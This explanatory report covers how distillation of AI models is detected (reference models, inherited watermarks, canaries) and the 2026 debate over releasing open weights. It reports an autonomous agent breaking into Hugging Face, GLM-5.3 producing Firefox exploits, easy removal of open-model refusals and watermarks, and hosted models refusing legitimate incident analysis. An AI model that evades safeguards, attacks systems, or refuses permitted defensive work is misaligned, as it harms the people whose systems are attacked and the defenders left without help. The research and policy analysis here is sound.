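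A poorly chosen reference model can make the result wrong. For an instruction-tuned Llama student distilled from GPT-OSS, accuracy was 100 percent with an earlier instruction-tuned Llama as the reference and zero with a base Llama.

The researchers then tried seven public models whose developers had named DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, six of them DeepSeek's own. Given ten candidate teachers, the method chose R1 every time. When the researchers removed R1's reasoning traces and scored only its final answers, accuracy fell to zero. R1's responses to one set of prompts averaged 5,086 words with the reasoning and 284 without it, so most of what the students had learned to imitate was missing.

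### Deciding whether there was a teacher at all

Choosing among candidates is easier than deciding whether any of them is the teacher, because some candidate always ranks first. Rawat and colleagues measure the gap between the two highest average scores and report distillation only if it exceeds a threshold τ. The auditor has to set τ using models whose history is known.

Half the tests in the next table include the true teacher among the candidates, so guessing would be right half the time. The last column applies a stricter rule that requires the gap to be statistically significant on two sets of prompts and to point to the same teacher on both.

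| How they set the threshold | Correct decisions | False accusations when the teacher was absent |
|---|---|---|
| On other students of the same teachers | 63 of 76 (82.9%) | 0 of 19 |
| On students of other teachers | 46 of 76 (60.5%) | 5 of 19 |
| On other students of R1 (public models) | 26 of 28 (92.9%) | 0 of 7 |

The second row is the closest to a real dispute about a teacher that no auditor has studied, and its result is not much better than guessing. The strength of the signal varies widely between teachers. The stricter rule detected all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, which writes no reasoning trace. A threshold low enough to detect Llama's students produces false accusations when the candidates are reasoning models. The good result in the last row comes from only seven models, so the actual false-alarm rate could be as high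 as 35 percent.

K3 would be a difficult case for this method. Moonshot has not published K3's base model, and an older Kimi model such as K2.6 might be a poor reference, because if Moonshot had already trained it on Claude's text, both models would predict Claude-like answers well and the score would understate the connection. Closed services usually hide their models' reasoning, so an auditor could compare only Fable's visible text. If Moonshot trained on the visible text too, the signal might be as faint as Llama's. The method also assumes one teacher and a final stage of fine-tuning, but K3's post-training ended by merging nine specialist models.

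An auditor of K3.1 Pro has a much better reference in K3, an earlier version of the same model. The auditor could test whether another company's text influenced the training between the two versions, but this test would provide no evidence about K3's own origins.

### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three well-known models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. They call the results preliminary.

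The clearest case concerns QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. With the November 2024 preview version as the reference, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first among the candidate teachers on both sets of prompts, well ahead of the next. R1 came out in January 2025, between the two versions, so it could have been a teacher for the later one. But R1 and QwQ-32B might instead share a teacher that was not among the candidates.

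For R1 itself, the researchers used an older and much smaller DeepSeek model as the reference. OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The researchers also looked for a quirk of OpenAI's o1 and o3, which use unusual characters outside the basic English set more often than other models do. They wrote o1's answers once with the original characters and once with plain-text codes in their place, then measured how much more the codes raised the student's loss than the reference model's.

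In the controlled experiment, four student models trained on o1's answers had gaps of 0.057 to 0.073. The largest gap for a model that probably had not learned from o1 was 0.037. R1's gap was 0.937, about 13 times the highest value in the experiment. A gap that large may have a cause other than training on o1's answers. R1 differs greatly from its reference model, and a newer model may be better at predicting unusual characters. Rawat and colleagues treat the quirk as a clue that needs support from other evidence. One of them works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

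The result for OpenAI's GPT-OSS is the weakest. OpenAI had published no suitable earlier version to use as a reference, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, which is far older. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest. GPT-OSS may have learned from them, or all three may have learned from o1, but the ranking could also result from the poor reference.

### Watermarks that pass to the student

A provider can make distillation easier to detect by putting a watermark in its model's text. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a new division at every position. The software slightly raises the scores of the green ones. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and G of n tokens turn out green, the test statistic is

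z = (G − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n)

Ordinary text scores around zero. A student model trained on watermarked text becomes slightly more likely to produce the same tokens, so its own text also scores above zero.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with access to a student model's weights, training on watermarked text can be detected with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even if only 5 percent of the training text carried the watermark. At that threshold, the test would wrongly flag one unrelated model in 100,000.

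The detection rate depends on how much text the tester scores. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the student writes green tokens 52 percent of the time. With the same false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, which requires z above 4.26, the formula gives:

| Tokens scored | Average z | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.8 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 40% |
| 20,000 | 5.7 | 92% |
| 50,000 | 8.9 | Over 99.9% |

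Anyone with the weights can generate 50,000 tokens with little compute. The tester has to count each repeated phrase only once, because 1,000 repetitions of the same green phrase are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence.

The low false-alarm rate also requires that the provider chose the key before the test. If it tried 100,000 keys on an unrelated model, one would probably pass. The provider could show that it chose the key beforehand by publishing a cryptographic hash of the key when it releases its model and revealing the key later. Until it reveals the key, outsiders have to trust whoever runs the test.

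Distillers can also remove the watermarks that a student model inherits from its teacher. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports eliminating them in two separate ways, by targeted paraphrasing of the training text and by counteracting the watermark as the student generates text. Failing to detect a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a model was not distilled from a watermarked one.

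It is unclear whether Fable 5 had a watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to machine-readable marking in Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026, and Fable 5 came out in June. Anthropic could have used a watermark earlier without announcing it. If it did, Anthropic or the government could support Bessent's claim by publishing the watermark key and the test results for K3, which anyone could check against K3's weights.

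### Which claims need logs

Comparing the weights of two published models can come close to establishing whether one is a modified copy of the other. For distillation, weights can at best show that text like the teacher's influenced the student, but not how the developer obtained that text. The developer might have bought it through fraudulent accounts, downloaded a public dataset, or trained on the output of another model that had learned from the same teacher. A watermark may survive some of these routes, so it does not distinguish between them either.

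That limits what weights can contribute to the dispute over K3, because the US government does not object to distillation as such. Kratsios calls distillation that produces smaller, more efficient models legitimate and objects to covert distillation on an industrial scale. According to Axios, the distinction depends on fraudulent accounts, evasion and breaches of terms. Two developers could train on the same text and get identical weights, one with permission and one without, and only account records, payments and contracts would show the difference.

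Logs have the opposite gap, since they show who received the text but not what the recipient did with it. Moonshot's training records could show that, but Moonshot keeps them private. A provider could also try to establish the link by planting a canary, a harmless random string, in its responses to accounts it suspects. It would then check how much probability the company's next published model assigns to the string. The distiller might filter the string out, though. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, Chinese developers already check the text they collect for such countermeasures.

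## The case for and against releasing the strongest models

Whether or not Moonshot used Claude's text to build K3, the release raised the question of whether anyone should publish the weights of a model this capable. In an open letter on 24 July 2026, three days before K3's weights came out, 25 companies and organisations urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models (Nvidia, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that he did not want a ban but did want mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

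### The case for release

The argument for publishing the strongest models has six premises:

1. Outsiders find faults in published models that the developer missed or did not report.
2. Some research is possible only with the weights.
3. People who run a model themselves keep control of it and of their data.
4. Published models increase competition.
5. People defending computer systems need strong models that no provider can restrict.
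6. These benefits outweigh the harm that release adds.

There is good evidence that outside scrutiny works. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 for hacking ability and agent hijacking, on which Z.ai had published nothing. Nvidia and the other signatories go further and compare open weights with open-source software, whose users find and repair flaws together, but flaws in a model are usually harder to repair. A programmer can usually see which lines of code cause a flaw and rewrite them, while someone who finds that K3 behaves badly usually can't tell which weights are responsible, and can't retrain the model because Moonshot kept the data. Amodei also doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

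Research with sparse autoencoders and backdoor scanners needs weights, as do some of AISI's own studies of how models work. But most experiments of this kind used models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and many used models with fewer than 10 billion, so they support releasing good models more clearly than releasing the very strongest. Still, nobody can be sure that a result from a small model holds for a model of K3's size without testing one that large.

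The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, which left its customers without the model for 19 days, illustrates the value of control. A company with its own copy of K3 could not lose access this way. Running a model privately also keeps data away from the developer, though it does not remove faults in the model. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a policy proposal from August 2026, cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

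Most private uses do not need a frontier model. The letter itself advises organisations to reserve such models for the hardest problems and run smaller, specialised ones for everything else.

Open-weight models can cost far less to use than closed ones, which helps attackers as well as other users. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculates that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28, about 45 times less. Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses. Just Security's proposal warns that cheap Chinese models are displacing American developers of open models, so competition among open developers could shrink even as closed companies face more of it.

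### Defenders and the Hugging Face intrusion

The claim that defenders need open weights was tested in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It first tried frontier models through commercial services, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. With that model, the company reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days.

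Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable had refused much of the work. Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, had the same problem as Hugging Face. He told SC Media that he still used the older Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of attacks.

The incident is strong evidence that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct a defender in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was several months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability and was still good enough for this job. Anthropic could also have prevented the refusals by approving Hugging Face's security team in advance. But that would not have kept the attacker's data and the credentials in it on Hugging Face's own systems, which is the other benefit Hugging Face mentions. Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a model they can run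 themselves before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

When it published the disclosure, Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used. According to Fortune, OpenAI later said that a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model then unreleased, had driven the incident. Keeping weights private therefore did not prevent the attack.

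It is unclear whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face understand an attack that had already happened, so that one successful investigation does not settle the question.

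### The case against release

The opposing argument also has six premises:

1. A developer cannot recall published weights.
2. People with the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. Nobody can monitor how people use private copies.
4. The developer cannot repair faults in copies that others have already taken.
5. The strongest models give attackers substantial help.
6. The harm this adds outweighs the benefits of release.

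Hardly anyone disputes that release is permanent. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. In practice, K3's size partly offsets this because few people can run it. If the large hosts dropped it, most users would lose access, though a government or a rich criminal group would not.

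Refusals trained into an open-weight model are often easy to remove. Tse and colleagues note that customers can sometimes weaken a hosted model's safeguards too, through the provider's own fine-tuning service. Some models also have few refusals to remove. K3, for example, attempted every attack that UK AISI and CAISI set it, even on a hosted copy.

Monitoring helps closed developers detect and stop abuse. Anthropic found the distillation campaigns by looking for patterns across thousands of accounts, and it could close those accounts. But providers miss some abuse, and most people who use a model of K3's size do so through a host that could also monitor for abuse if it chose to.

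Repairing an open-weight model depends on its users. If Moonshot found a dangerous fault in K3, it could publish a corrected version, but every host and every builder of a derivative would have to adopt it. The developer of a closed model can replace a faulty version for everyone at once, though it can also use that control to change a model its customers were happy with.

These four differences matter mainly because the models can cause harm. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study by Epoch AI, provides the clearest evidence of this. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before the repaired version reaches users. The study tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox during that interval, using only information available at the time.

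| Target | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six Firefox versions, 17 September to 26 October 2026 | All six compromised, the fastest in 12 hours | About $1,000 in computing for each success |
| Google Chrome | No success | About $100,000 in total |

Anyone who opened the attacking web page in Firefox could have lost files and saved passwords. The $1,000 figure excludes preparation, which brought the total for Firefox to more than $100,000. An attacker would also have to do some of that preparation. The recent attacks also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

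Ament and colleagues used hosted copies of GLM-5.3. The providers could have blocked the attacks, but none of their safeguards intervened. The study therefore shows what the model can do, but not how much private copies add to the danger. The providers could still tighten their controls, but nobody can do so for a copy on an attacker's own machine.

### Marginal risk

Even a dangerous model may add little danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. The amount a release adds is its marginal risk:

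marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose attackers would use a model in 50 successful attacks a year, but would have carried out 40 of them anyway with other tools. The marginal risk is ten attacks a year, minus any attacks that defenders stop with the same model. If defenders stop more than ten, the release reduces harm.

The result depends heavily on what one assumes attackers can already use. Anthropic reports that its closed model Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and produced 8 complete attacks from 21 Windows fixes. Compared with Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could do nothing fundamentally new. But Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so most attackers did not have it.

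It is fairer to compare an open-weight model with the closed models attackers can use, with their safeguards on. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests and never got past those of Claude models. If that holds in general, GLM-5.3's marginal risk is large. However, the researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Safeguards that stop simple techniques may also still fail against a determined attacker.

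The risk added by releasing a model also depends on which other open models are available. GLM-5.3's weights came out around the end of August, and K3.1 Pro's in November. Ament and colleagues thought K3.1 Pro might be even better at this kind of attack, so if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights private, attackers might have had to wait only two or three months for something comparable. This makes the marginal risk of any single release look small. But every developer can reason this way about the others, and then all of them release. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable.

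### How the open-closed gap changes the answer

The gap between closed and open models gives defenders a head start if they can use the best closed model while attackers have to wait for an open one. In July, AISI estimated that the gap for hacking was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

Let g be the gap in months, and d the number of months defenders need to prepare for what the new model can do. Attackers with the open model then have

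max(0, d − g)

months before the defences are ready. For three gaps and three kinds of threat, that gives:

| Time defenders need | Gap of 4 months | Gap of 7 months | Gap of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 months | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 36 months | 32 | 29 | 26 |

The middle row is the only one where the length of the gap decides whether release is safe. Even the shortest gap is enough if defenders are quick, and none of these gaps helps much if they need years. Amodei puts pandemic viruses in the slow category, because a capable model might help someone make one quickly while a defence would take years to build. On that view, a model that passes the threshold for biological weapons would be unsafe to release even if closed models had passed it ten months earlier.

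Defenders do use the head start. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic gave the model to defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Yet GLM-5.3 compromised every Firefox version in Epoch's test several months later. Because each published fix can reveal a flaw that attackers may use until users have the update, shipping fixes sooner would help more against this kind of attack than a longer gap between models. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but the successful attacks took less than two days.

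The formula also assumes that closed models' safeguards block attackers but not defenders. If the safeguards were useless, attackers would have the same abilities as soon as the closed model came out, and the open release would add little. If the safeguards also blocked defenders, as they blocked Hugging Face, those defenders could start preparing only when the open model came out, so the gap would not help them.

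### What developers can do before release

A developer loses most of its control over a model once it releases the weights, so it has to reduce the risk beforehand. The developer of a closed model can test the system its customers will use, including the safeguards. Tse and colleagues argue that the developer of an open-weight model should instead test the most dangerous version that a well-equipped outsider could make from it.

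Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model internally to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared the result with other models. This version still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. It was only slightly better at biology than existing open models. These results helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights. The test covered only two fields and the training methods that OpenAI knew at the time. Somebody with better methods could make the same weights more capable a year later, and OpenAI could not take them back.

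Filtering the pretraining data removes dangerous material before the model can learn from it. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences. In the studies they cite, models that had never seen the material resisted later attempts to restore the knowledge far better than models patched after training, and performed equally well on unrelated tasks. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Researchers do not yet know which texts produce which abilities, a particular problem for hacking, which draws on the same programming skill that makes a model useful. Outsiders cannot check the filtering unless the developer publishes the data. Amodei mentions newer research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training a model in modules, so that a developer could leave out the module with the dangerous abilities and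 publish the rest. Researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

In a staged release, selected users get the model before everyone else. Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners would have access in controlled environments first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register to use their best hacking models.

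The delay gave a few defenders two extra weeks. It did not make the published model safe, judging by how easily Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in September. Two weeks is also short compared with the months that AISI thinks defenders now have. However, a staged release lets the developer stop if the partners find something alarming.

Z.ai also helped to write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which it published with the safety organisation Concordia AI in November 2026. The framework has three zones:

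- In the green zone, the remaining risk is acceptable even after others have modified the model, and the developer may publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer limits access, for example to vetted researchers or to a hosted service, or releases the model in stages.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

A model's zone depends on what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society can withstand the harm. The thresholds should be stricter for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot step in after release. The framework relies on an overall judgement rather than a formula for combining these four factors, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Each developer also judges its own product. If a model turns out after release to belong in the red zone, its developer can only ask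 hosts and other users for help.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a practical example of structured access, and say that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Fasano and colleagues' results show that evaluating before release may guarantee little, because a developer can finish its evaluations and still release a model with weak safeguards.

### The dispute of July 2026

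The letter's first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and Mozilla. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August.

Nvidia and the other signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can easily trace or undo modified versions. They argue that closed models also carry risks, because a few companies become single points of failure whose mistakes outsiders cannot see. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also want action against unlawful copying through distillation,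 but no limits on the technique itself.

Amodei wants tighter controls on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, which it could do in secret. Banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not prevent that, and it would not stop criminals either. He says that testing would have to be global to work, and that even China might agree to testing for biological weapons risks.

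Neither side wants a ban, and both say that open weights improve access, competition and customers' control. They differ on what should happen when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of problem an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Waiting is riskier than usual with open weights, because harm from a released model can lead to rules for the next one, but the released model cannot be recalled. However, a demanding test could exclude small developers if the threshold for "sufficiently capable" were set too low.

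Both sides also have money at stake. 凤凰网's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, while cheap open models benefit Nvidia, which sells chips, and Microsoft, which sells cloud services. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed-model companies of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they do not show which argument is right.

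### What governments did

The US government was already considering action when the letter appeared. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) mentions possible sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation. Just Security's proposal explains that a simple ban would fail because a law cannot remove K3 from the computers that already hold it, though it could make the model harder to use. The Commerce Department could forbid American companies to host particular Chinese models under its powers over foreign information technology, which it used against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024. The proposal recommends public testing first, so that any restriction is based on evidence, and estimates that a strong testing programme at CAISI would cost $60 million a year.

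Testing became faster. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. But The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release did not cover open ones. The review would therefore miss the models that nobody can withdraw after release, though a voluntary American scheme would have had little influence over Moonshot or Z.ai even if it had covered open models.

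China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published a new version of its AI safety framework in September. Tse and colleagues write that the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses. The guidance covers how to release models responsibly and leaves the decision to release with the developer.

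### Deep access for auditors instead of release

Some benefits of release do not require giving everyone the weights. A closed developer could give vetted auditors access, on secure machines, to its model's weights, its internal activations and a version without safeguards. It could also show them the training data and intermediate checkpoints, which Moonshot has not published. For an audit, this could be better than downloading K3. A government could require such access for models above a certain level of ability, which would also answer Amodei's call for testing.

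The auditors would still depend on the developer, which could choose friendly ones, limit their time or end the arrangement, as OpenAI did when it revoked Agarwal's access for sending a biology benchmark. A legal right of access could prevent much of this, but the many people who can examine a public model without asking anyone would be harder to replace. Fireworks AI did not need Moonshot's permission to look inside K3, and Epoch's researchers did not need Z.ai's to test GLM-5.3. Other researchers could not repeat an audit to check for mistakes unless they too had access.

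Auditing also does not help people who want to use the model. It would not lower prices or let a hospital keep its records on its own computers, and Hugging Face would still have needed a model it could run itself on the weekend of the attack.
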